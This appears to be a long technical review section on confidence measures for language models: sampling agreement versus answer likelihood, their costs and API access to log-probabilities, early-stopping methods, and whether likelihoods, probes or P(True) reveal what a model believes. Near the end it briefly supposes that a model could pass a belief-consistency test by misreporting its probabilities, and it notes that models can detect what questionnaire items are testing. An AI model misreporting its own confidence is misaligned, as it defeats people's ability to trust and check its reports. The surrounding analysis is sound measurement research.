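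Published comparisons often leave out the information needed to repeat them. Kim and Kang examined fifteen confidence methods from twelve studies and found that only eleven were reported with the full text that preceded the scored answer, and seven had code available.

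## Cost and access

Measuring sampled agreement is slower and usually more expensive than computing the log-likelihood of a supplied answer, because the model has to generate new tokens instead of only processing existing ones. However, agreement can be calculated from the model's text alone, while log-likelihood requires access to its log-probabilities.

### Reading tokens and generating them

Teacher forcing and generation take about the same arithmetic per token, roughly two operations for each of the model's parameters. But teacher forcing processes all positions in parallel, so the processor fetches the parameters from memory only once for a whole supplied text, while generation requires a new fetch for every token.

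A model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and memory with a bandwidth of two terabytes per second takes 8 milliseconds to deliver them. Generating 100 tokens takes at least 0.8 seconds because the parameters must be fetched again for each token, while reading 100 supplied tokens takes little longer than one fetch. LLM Reference's *Using GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI API* also listed a higher price for output than for input in September 2026, with OpenAI's model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

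Caching the prompt can reduce computation for both measures. The model's internal results for the prompt do not depend on what follows, so software can store and reuse them for every candidate or sample. With a 200-token prompt and four candidates of five tokens each, the model processes 200 + 4 × 5 = 220 tokens with a cache, compared with 4 × 205 = 820 without one.

Hosted services charge for caching differently. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, storing a prompt for GPT-5.6 costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later use is discounted. If that discount were 50%, sending the same prompt twenty times would cost as much as sending it 10.75 times without caching.

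The table compares the two measures for short answers and for answers that follow a 2,000-token reasoning trace, with the same 200-token prompt.

| Task | Method | Tokens read | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-token answer | Score four candidates | 220 | 0 |
| Five-token answer | Draw 20 samples | 200 | 100 |
| Answer after a trace | Write one trace and score the answer | 205 | about 2,000 |
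| Answer after a trace | Draw 20 samples | 200 | about 40,000 |

For short answers, the cost of either method hardly matters. When the model writes a reasoning trace before each answer, sampling costs about twenty times as much as log-likelihood. At $50 per million output tokens, a question costs $2.00 with sampling and $0.10 with log-likelihood. But the log-likelihood score covers only one line of reasoning, and the model would have to write several traces before their likelihoods could be averaged.

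Drawing more samples increases the waiting time much less than the price. A server can generate twenty samples in parallel because each time it fetches the parameters, it can use them for all twenty. If the server has enough memory, the user waits about as long as the longest trace takes to generate.

### Measured times

Ordinary generation already computes the probability of every token, so recording the likelihood of the model's own answer takes almost no extra computation. A separate pass is necessary only if something has altered those probabilities, as the grammar does in Dmitriev and Liba's sports system. Their separate pass took 150 milliseconds, about a tenth as long as generation. This implies that one output takes about 1.5 seconds to generate, and twenty generated one after another would take about 30 seconds.

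When a player was small or the resulting confidence in their jersey number was low, the system enlarged the image around that player and ran the model again. This took an average of 1.93 passes per image, including the first. For the smallest quarter of players, the F1 score for jersey numbers rose by 0.14. But the share of correctly read numbers that the system failed to attach to the right player rose from 0.057 to 0.068.

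Nguyen measured longer times for three models with seven to eight billion parameters.

| Score | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the response | 1.5 s | 4.8 s | 3.9 s |
| Word overlap between two responses | 0.5 s | 2.9 s | 2.8 s |
| Self-assessment before answering | 0.5 s | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |

Likelihood looks slow here because the model has to write its response first. If the system is going to use that response anyway, computing the score adds very little time. The figures for word overlap are puzzling because generating two responses should take longer than generating one. They may count only the second response or reflect a shorter length limit, so they are not evidence that sampling is faster.

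For the self-assessment, the program asks the model whether it is confident it can answer, and reads the probability of "YES" relative to "NO" from a single token. This method was three to six times as fast as the likelihood score but separated right answers from wrong ones less well. It suits a system that has to decide, before the small model starts writing, whether to pass a question to a larger one.

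Nguyen also calculated how much the likelihood score helps in such a system. Sending the 40% of questions with the lowest likelihoods to a larger model raised accuracy from 35.8% to 55.8%, while sending a random 40% would have raised it to about 53.0%. When 80% of questions were sent, accuracy was 74.1% with the score and would have been about 70.1% at random. Sending all of them gave 78.7%. Most of the improvement came from the larger model, and the score added only a few points.

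### Stopping the sampling early

Many questions do not need twenty samples, because the first few already agree. A method called Adaptive Consistency, or ASC, checks after each sample whether the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, set out the calculation. Let v₁ and v₂ be the numbers of votes for the two most common answers, and let p be the leader's long-run share of the votes between them. ASC gives p a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1, and stops when the probability that p exceeds one half passes a threshold. If all the samples so far agree, that probability is:

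P(p > 1/2) = 1 − (1/2)^(v₁ + 1)

Three matching answers give 0.94 and four give 0.97, so the method stops after four when the threshold is 0.95. If one sample disagrees, the leading answer needs six votes before the method stops.

Kim and colleagues' own method, ReASC, also uses the model's confidence in each response. It accepts the first response if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it keeps sampling and counts a confident response as more than one vote. It measures confidence over the least certain tenth of the passages in a response, because an average over the whole response can hide one doubtful step. The table shows results for a Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters, with savings in computation measured against 16 samples for every question.

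| Dataset | Accuracy, 16 samples | Saving, ASC | Saving, ReASC | Accuracy, ReASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.1% | 62.5% | 68.6% | 92.0% |
| MATH500 | 71.6% | 42.8% | 47.8% | 71.4% |
| Omni-Math (olympiad problems) | 29.9% | 27.1% | 31.2% | 30.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.5% | 39.8% | 53.2% | 30.0% |

Most of the saving comes from counting votes, which needs no confidence score. A version of ReASC that set its threshold on marked answers did slightly better on GSM8K, saving 71.1%. The savings are smaller on harder tests, where the samples disagree more. For a small Llama model on Omni-Math, ASC saved only 7%. ReASC saved 22%, but accuracy fell from 16.1% to 15.3%.

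The version of ReASC in the table needs no marked answers, but it sets its threshold from the first responses to all the test questions. A live service would need a set of earlier questions to set a threshold this way.

*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) uses each response as evidence in a Bayesian calculation. If a response has confidence C and there are K possible answers, the method multiplies the score of that response's answer by C and the score of every other answer by (1 − C)/(K − 1). It then rescales the scores to sum to one and stops sampling when the highest score passes a threshold. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the first two responses both give 408, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.80. The score for 408 is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, and the score for the other answer is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. After rescaling, 408 has a score of 0.97, so two samples are enough for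 a threshold of 0.95.

On five reasoning benchmarks, this method cut the average number of responses from 16.0 to 6.7 and kept accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of ordinary voting. Aghazadeh and colleagues prove that the chance of error when the method stops is at most 1 minus the threshold, but they assume that each confidence is the true probability of being right. After a single response, the rescaled score equals C, so if the model's token probabilities give a wrong answer a confidence of 0.99, the method stops immediately and keeps that answer.

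Early stopping also distorts the agreement rate. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer with probability 0.8. The first four samples all give that answer 41% of the time, and ASC then stops with an agreement rate of 1. Four matching samples are good evidence of which answer is most likely, but much weaker evidence of how large its lead is. A system that uses the agreement rate as a confidence score should therefore draw a fixed number of samples.

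### Learning to predict agreement from one response

Another way to reduce computation is to sample in advance. Zollo and colleagues fit a calibrator to pairs of responses to unlabeled questions, so each later question needs only one response. They tested it with reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions. The table gives averages over their 36 combinations of model and dataset.

| Confidence score | Responses per new question | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
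|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood of the response | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| The same score, calibrated to agreement | 1 | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state | 1 | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Agreement rate | 100 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

A single response can give calibration as good as 100 samples, but it is much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Calibrating the likelihood did not improve its ranking of answers. The classifier did somewhat better because it learned a new score, using five responses to each of its training questions.

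The calibrated likelihood needed 800 responses in advance, two for each of 400 questions. After about 42 new questions, it requires fewer responses in total than drawing twenty samples every time. This advantage depends on the new questions resembling the old ones. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the likelihood calibrator on one mathematics dataset and used it on another, the average ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the uncalibrated likelihood. The classifier's average ECE was 0.095. Sampling 100 responses to the new questions gave 0.035 without any fitting.

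### Which log-probabilities a service returns

A server can return log-probabilities for the tokens it generates, the tokens in the prompt, or both. FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs* describes log-probabilities for generated tokens as standard in OpenAI's interface, while those for prompt tokens are an extension from vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models. Scoring a supplied answer requires log-probabilities for prompt tokens, because the user puts the answer at the end of the prompt. A reply in *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, on vLLM's forum, recommends this method for comparing multiple-choice options without generating anything.

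Hugging Face's server software, TGI, can do the same. According to *Add scores output from TGI*, the operator has to enable the feature when starting the server, and users have to ask for it in each request. Someone renting access to another company's server may therefore be unable to use it.

Log-probabilities for generated tokens are enough to score an answer the model wrote itself. They can also be used to score a supplied one-token answer, such as an option letter, if the service lists it among the alternatives. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* requested twenty alternatives per token from a small GPT-4.1 model. Longer supplied answers are harder to score. For example, scoring "Canberra" requires the probability of "berra" after "Can", which the service reports only if the model generates "Can".

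OpenAI's strongest reasoning models do not return log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with the reasoning effort set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

The restriction is older than GPT-6. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, it began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities with reasoning turned off, but a user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* got an empty list after asking for output in a fixed JSON format. GPT-4.1 returned them in that format. Alves and Vermeersch got good results by scoring one field of a JSON reply, which would have been impossible with that user's set-up.

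Google offered more access to log-probabilities for a time, then withdrew it for newer models. A Gemini 1.5 user complained in *Get logprobs at output token level* of reaching a daily limit after three requests. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for the chosen tokens and their top alternatives on Google's cloud platform. They later stopped working for preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1, according to a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug and was told on Google's forum that the change was intended and applied to all 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

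Anthropic's API for its Claude models has historically not provided log-probabilities. This limits research as well as products. Berriche and colleagues audited ten models but compared likelihood with generated answers only for the eight open-weight ones, leaving out GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Sampling and ASC work with all of these services because they need only the text of the replies. ReASC needs more than text because its confidence score averages log-probabilities over the entire vocabulary, far more than a list of twenty alternatives provides. Zollo and colleagues also tested a classifier that works from text alone, using a small open-weight model to encode each question and response. Its AUROC was 0.705, almost the same as with access to the original model's internal state.

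Hosted services can limit how people sample. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 models do not accept a temperature or top-p setting when reasoning is on. The agreement rate therefore estimates how often the model gives a particular answer under OpenAI's sampling settings, and users cannot tune the temperature to improve the rate's calibration.

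## Whether answer likelihood shows what a model believes

Researchers often want to use an answer's likelihood to learn what a model believes, but saying that a model believes an answer is a stronger claim than saying that it is likely to write it. A high likelihood could mean that the model would give the answer, that the answer is plausible text at that point, or that the model represents the answer as true.

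An answer's likelihood depends on more than whether the model believes the answer. After "A common mistake is to think that the capital of Australia is", a good model gives "Sydney" a high likelihood because Sydney is *not* the capital. After "What is the capital of Australia?", "Sydney" may still get far more probability than "Thursday", because it is the right kind of answer and often appears near "Australia". A correct answer in clumsy wording gets a low likelihood even from a model that answers every related question correctly.

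| What a high likelihood might show | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model would give the answer | Samples at a temperature of 1 contain it about as often as the likelihood predicts |
| The answer is plausible text | Tempting false answers also score well, and true answers in unusual wording score badly |
| The model represents the answer as true | True answers beat tempting false ones in any wording, and the model rejects the answer's negation, accepts its consequences and acts on it |

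The first reading is true by definition if the score includes an end marker and the sampler leaves the probabilities unchanged. The other two need evidence from outside the score.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman and colleagues looked for facts that a model's internal state reveals but its outputs do not. They define knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers. For each question, they take every pair of one correct and one plausible incorrect answer, and compute:

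K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

K, like within-question discrimination, compares only answers to the same question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the method ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

They compared four scores: the likelihood, the length-normalised likelihood, P(True) and the output of a probe. The probe is a linear classifier on the model's hidden states, like the one Alves and Vermeersch trained to predict correctness.

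The test had about 1,700 questions for each of three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, all of which are hard to guess. The candidate answers to each question were the model's greedy answer, 1,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1, and the reference answer if the samples didn't include it. A larger language model marked the candidates, and its accuracy was above 99% when checked against human marks.

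The table shows Gemma's scores for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct | Likelihood | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
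| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The likelihood ranks three pairs correctly, all involving "Volvo", and the probe ranks all eight correctly. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

The probe had a higher average K than any other score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its relative advantage over the best of the other scores averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best of the three output-based scores, so the models could often recognise a correct answer that they were unlikely to write.

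In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate although no sample contained that answer. In 7.2% of questions, it was also true that no sample was correct in any wording and that the reference answer had a likelihood below 0.01.

This result is a problem for both sampling and likelihood. An answer missing from 1,000 samples probably has a probability below 0.003, and more samples would only measure that probability more precisely. Teacher forcing can score the missing answer directly, but the score is also tiny because it comes from the same output distribution. If the probe's ranking reflects knowledge, a low value on either measure doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

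The two measures were also almost equally good at choosing an answer. Averaged over the three models, the most frequent of the 1,000 samples was correct for 22.0% of questions and the most likely one for 22.3%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. Using the probe to choose raised accuracy to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. Most of the possible gain was therefore unavailable because the models did not produce the answers.

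### What a probe can establish

K depends only on the order of the scores. In the Volvo example, the probe gave even its top answer, "Volvo Buses", a score below 0.5, so as a true-or-false classifier it would have rejected all six answers. Ranking "Volvo Buses" first is weaker evidence that the model believes it than classifying it as true would be.

A probe is also trained on answers labeled correct or incorrect, so it can learn features that merely correlate with correctness. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against some of these by removing facts that overlapped with the test set and by training on questions that the model had answered correctly, so that the probe would learn to separate answers to the same question instead of easy questions from hard ones. But the correct training answers matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a temperature of 2,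 which tends to produce odder text. If the probe learned to prefer tidy, dataset-style names, it would favor a reference answer that the researchers had added by hand. A classifier given only the text of the answers would be a natural control.

Such controls can change the conclusion. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four sampled answers to each of 39 questions. It picked a correct one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, did so 35 times. Most of the sets of four contained an unreadable answer, and avoiding it was often sufficient to pick a correct one.

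In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) raise a different objection, that much apparently hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the model answered "YES" to all of them. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the "YES" and "NO" logits also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.887. This difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was above the threshold for answering "YES" in every case. Replacing that threshold with one fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For a model with eight billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the logit difference.

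Villuri and colleagues use the two scores to tell three cases apart:

- If the logit difference ranks answers well but the replies are wrong, the threshold is in the wrong place.
- If only the probe ranks them well, the model computes something that its answer doesn't express.
- If neither does, there is no sign that the model has the information. On a task that required tracking a long path through a grid, the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.58.

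A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. Their P(True) score depends on the same kind of logit difference, and a shift that affects all answers to a question equally doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change K. Surface features might explain part of the gap. The choice of output-based scores might too, since the study tested only three and the definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible one. Adding up the likelihoods of an answer's different wordings might narrow the gap in general, but it would not have helped with the Volvo bus, where the wrong answer "BMW" alone had a likelihood of 0.761.

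### Measuring beliefs that training changes

The likelihood of a fixed answer is more informative when researchers compare it before and after training. An awkward wording lowers the score both times, so much of its effect cancels out. The comparison also has no sampling error, and it can detect changes in answers that the model would still rarely give. If training raises an answer's likelihood from 0.000001 to 0.001, teacher forcing shows a thousandfold increase, while twenty samples would most likely not include the answer either time.

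The effect of answer format does not cancel. Training a model to reply with a bare number raises the likelihood of every bare number. The toolkit by Marques and colleagues, which fine-tunes small models on false sums, deals with this by normalising over the same list of candidates each time and by first training the model on the correct answers to all 81 additions. A copy of that model then learns one fixed false answer for each addition, such as 29 for "3 + 5 =". Because the model has already learned the format in the first stage, a later rise in the probability of 29 can't come from format alone.

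The software reports the probabilities of the true and the false answer side by side, which shows how far one has replaced the other. But a model could assign a high probability to 29 because it has memorised a string. The toolkit therefore includes tests of whether a change spreads to additions outside the training data:

1. Retrain the model that learned false sums on the correct answers to 57 additions, and see whether the other 24 recover too. If they do, the model has relearned arithmetic and not just those 57 answers.
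2. Train a model on a false rule, such as adding 18 to every sum, and test it on the 24 additions it hasn't seen. A control model learns answers with random offsets from 1 to 18, which it cannot work out for new additions.
3. Repeat this with a rule that arithmetic doesn't supply, which adds 18 if the first number is at least as large as the second and 9 if it is smaller.

The manual describes these tests without reporting results, so it shows how to measure a change in belief but not whether one occurs.

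In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to beliefs about the self. They trained ten open-weight models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The reactions in each training set all reflected the same belief, one of six: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The reactions almost never named the belief.

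The researchers then presented situations from a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each situation had six fixed replies, one for each belief, and the researchers counted the reply with the highest length-normalised likelihood as the model's choice. The share of choices matching the trained belief rose from 16.7%, the chance level, to between 31% and 41% on kinds of question that the training had not covered. Training on emotionally neutral replies did not produce this shift.

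Part of the shift came from certain sentences becoming more likely in general. For one Llama model, Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after a neutral opening, much like the neutral-prompt correction for surface form competition. The shift fell from about 22 percentage points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. This doesn't rule out a belief about oneself, which could reasonably apply in every situation, but the same pattern would appear if the training had only made a type of sentence more probable.

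Behaviour on unrelated tasks is therefore better evidence. The researchers let models answer "I don't know" to factual questions, which were absent from the training data. Models trained on the belief that they are incapable chose this option 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the belief that they are capable, counting only questions that both answered correctly without the option. The effect was not always specific to the belief about capability. In a Gemma model, the other negative beliefs also increased "I don't know" answers, by more than half as much. The researchers found no clear effect on behaviour for the belief of being unlovable.

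### Asking the model instead

Another method, P(True), is to ask the model whether an answer is true. In tests by Gekhman and colleagues, P(True) ranked answers better than likelihood did for all three models. Phalod compared the two measures on multiple-choice questions and got a more mixed result. The table gives AUROCs for P(True) and for the candidate-normalised likelihood without length normalisation.

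| Model | ARC-Challenge, likelihood | ARC-Challenge, P(True) | TruthfulQA, likelihood | TruthfulQA, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Phi-2 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

P(True) did better than likelihood for three of the five models on ARC-Challenge, but worse for all five on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. If a 10% error rate is tolerated, the larger Qwen model could answer 46% of the ARC questions using P(True) and 33% using likelihood. On TruthfulQA, it could answer 0.3% using P(True) and 12% using likelihood. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 means that its P(True) tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

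The comparison is slightly unfair because P(True) was applied to answers chosen by length-normalised likelihood, while the likelihood score was applied to its own choices. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Asking the smaller Qwen model to audit the answer, rather than just asking whether it was correct, raised its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. The results of the two tests may differ because a model can detect a slip in its reasoning more easily than a falsehood it learned as fact. Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, since the tests differ in many other ways.

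A model may also detect what questions about its own character are testing. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open-weight models standard self-rating questionnaires about values and personality. They also computed the log-likelihoods of 520 fixed replies to real requests for advice, opinions and ideas. Ratings from 681 people had linked many of these replies to particular values and traits.

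Two questionnaires about values ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between a questionnaire and the answer likelihoods was only about 0.3. For personality traits, the correlations were 0.77 between questionnaires and at most 0.26 between questionnaires and answer likelihoods.

Models answer questionnaires consistently partly because the wording makes it obvious what each item measures. Models could usually identify what a questionnaire item measured, but almost never what a realistic reply measured. When Song and colleagues replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say, and disguised the other items in the same way, the models' answers became less consistent. The drop was clear for personality and weaker for values.

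The likelihoods did not necessarily reveal the models' real values, because replies that expressed the same value did not get similar likelihoods. The scores therefore showed no sign of a stable preference. The models may have no such preference, or the wording of a long reply may affect its likelihood so much that the value it expresses hardly matters. Human ratings of the same replies showed some consistency, so the replies were not meaningless. Dividing the scores by the number of tokens did not remove their disagreement with the questionnaires, so length is not the main explanation for it.

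### Whether a model acts on its probabilities

A belief should also explain what its holder does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition and, in a separate conversation, ask it whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They don't assume how bad each kind of mistake is. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decisions, two things should hold.

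First, the stated probability should contain all the information about the patient's condition that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. It diagnoses 40 of these patients, of whom 24 are ill, and rules out the condition in the other 60, of whom 6 are ill. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, but 60% of the patients the model diagnoses are ill, compared with 10% of the rest, so its decisions reflect information that the stated probability leaves out.

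Second, as the stated probability rises, the decisions should move towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. A model that diagnosed the condition less often at 80% than at 40% would usually fail this requirement.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The first requirement failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, though often by a small amount. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the others. Recalibrating the probabilities did not help. The second requirement clearly failed only once, for Llama 4 Scout on fever.

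They tested only written probabilities, but the method works for any score. One could use the likelihood of "yes" as the probability and check whether it accounts for the model's decisions better than the written probability does. Even a perfect result would show only that the data are consistent with a nearly rational agent that holds the belief, because a model could also pass by misreporting its probabilities and acting to match.

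### Whether the probabilities fit together

The probability of a claim and the probability of its negation should add up to 1. The softmax makes the probabilities of all possible complete outputs after a single prompt sum to 1, but nothing guarantees that probabilities from different prompts will be consistent with each other.

The requirement doesn't apply to the likelihoods of ordinary statements. A model spreads probability over all possible strings, so "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital" can both have tiny likelihoods. Their ratio depends partly on how often people write each kind of sentence. A fair test needs a closed question, such as "Is it true that the label is X?", with "yes" and "no" as the only answers.

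Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran this test on 160 items, each with three possible labels. For example, one sentence could support another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it was right and whether it was *not* right, which made 480 pairs of questions. They compared two measures from Qwen3.8-27B with the output of Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text.

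| Measure | Average distance of the two probabilities' sum from 1 | Pairs with both probabilities on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, likelihood of "yes" relative to "no" | 0.293 | 42% |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 12% |
| Jev | 0.064 | 7% |

The likelihood-based measure was the least coherent. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 0.74 on average instead of 1, and Qwen rejected both in 196 of the 480 pairs. Someone who sold a bet on each at those average prices, with a payout of 1 for the winning bet, would lose 0.26 whichever was true. Qwen also gave the negation too little probability when the question listed the other two labels instead of using "not", so that word wasn't the only cause. Its answers were no more coherent when it was more confident.

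Jev made smaller errors in the opposite direction. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Its violations for negations were about five times what random variation between repeated requests would produce.

A model can be coherent without having accurate beliefs, because one that gives 0.5 to every claim and its negation passes this test. Coherence is also separate from acting consistently. Yamin and colleagues checked whether a patient's overall probability of illness matched the weighted average over subgroups, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check.

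### The case for and against the word "belief"

The best argument for using the word "belief" is practical. Wu and colleagues use it for a pattern of responses that behaves as a psychological theory says a belief should, and make no claim about experience. By that standard, a change in answer likelihood can count as evidence of a new belief if it appears across many situations and predicts behaviour in other tasks. Li and colleagues note that people's probabilities for three or more competing possibilities also tend to add up to more than 1. We still say that people have beliefs, so incoherence alone is not a decisive objection.

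The objections apply mainly to treating a single likelihood as a degree of belief. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing only the text before the answers raised their average score about fivefold, whereas asking a person for a short reply doesn't make them five times as sure of a fact. Candidate normalisation can remove some of this dependence on format, but Qwen's probabilities were incoherent even after normalisation over "yes" and "no".

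The measures can also disagree, with no obvious reason to prefer one. For the Volvo bus, Gemma would usually write "BMW", which has a likelihood of 0.761. When asked to check the answers, it gives "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" the same 98% probability of being correct. A classifier trained on its hidden states ranks "Volvo Buses" first. The likelihood accurately describes what the model would write, but calling it the model's belief would ignore the other two results.
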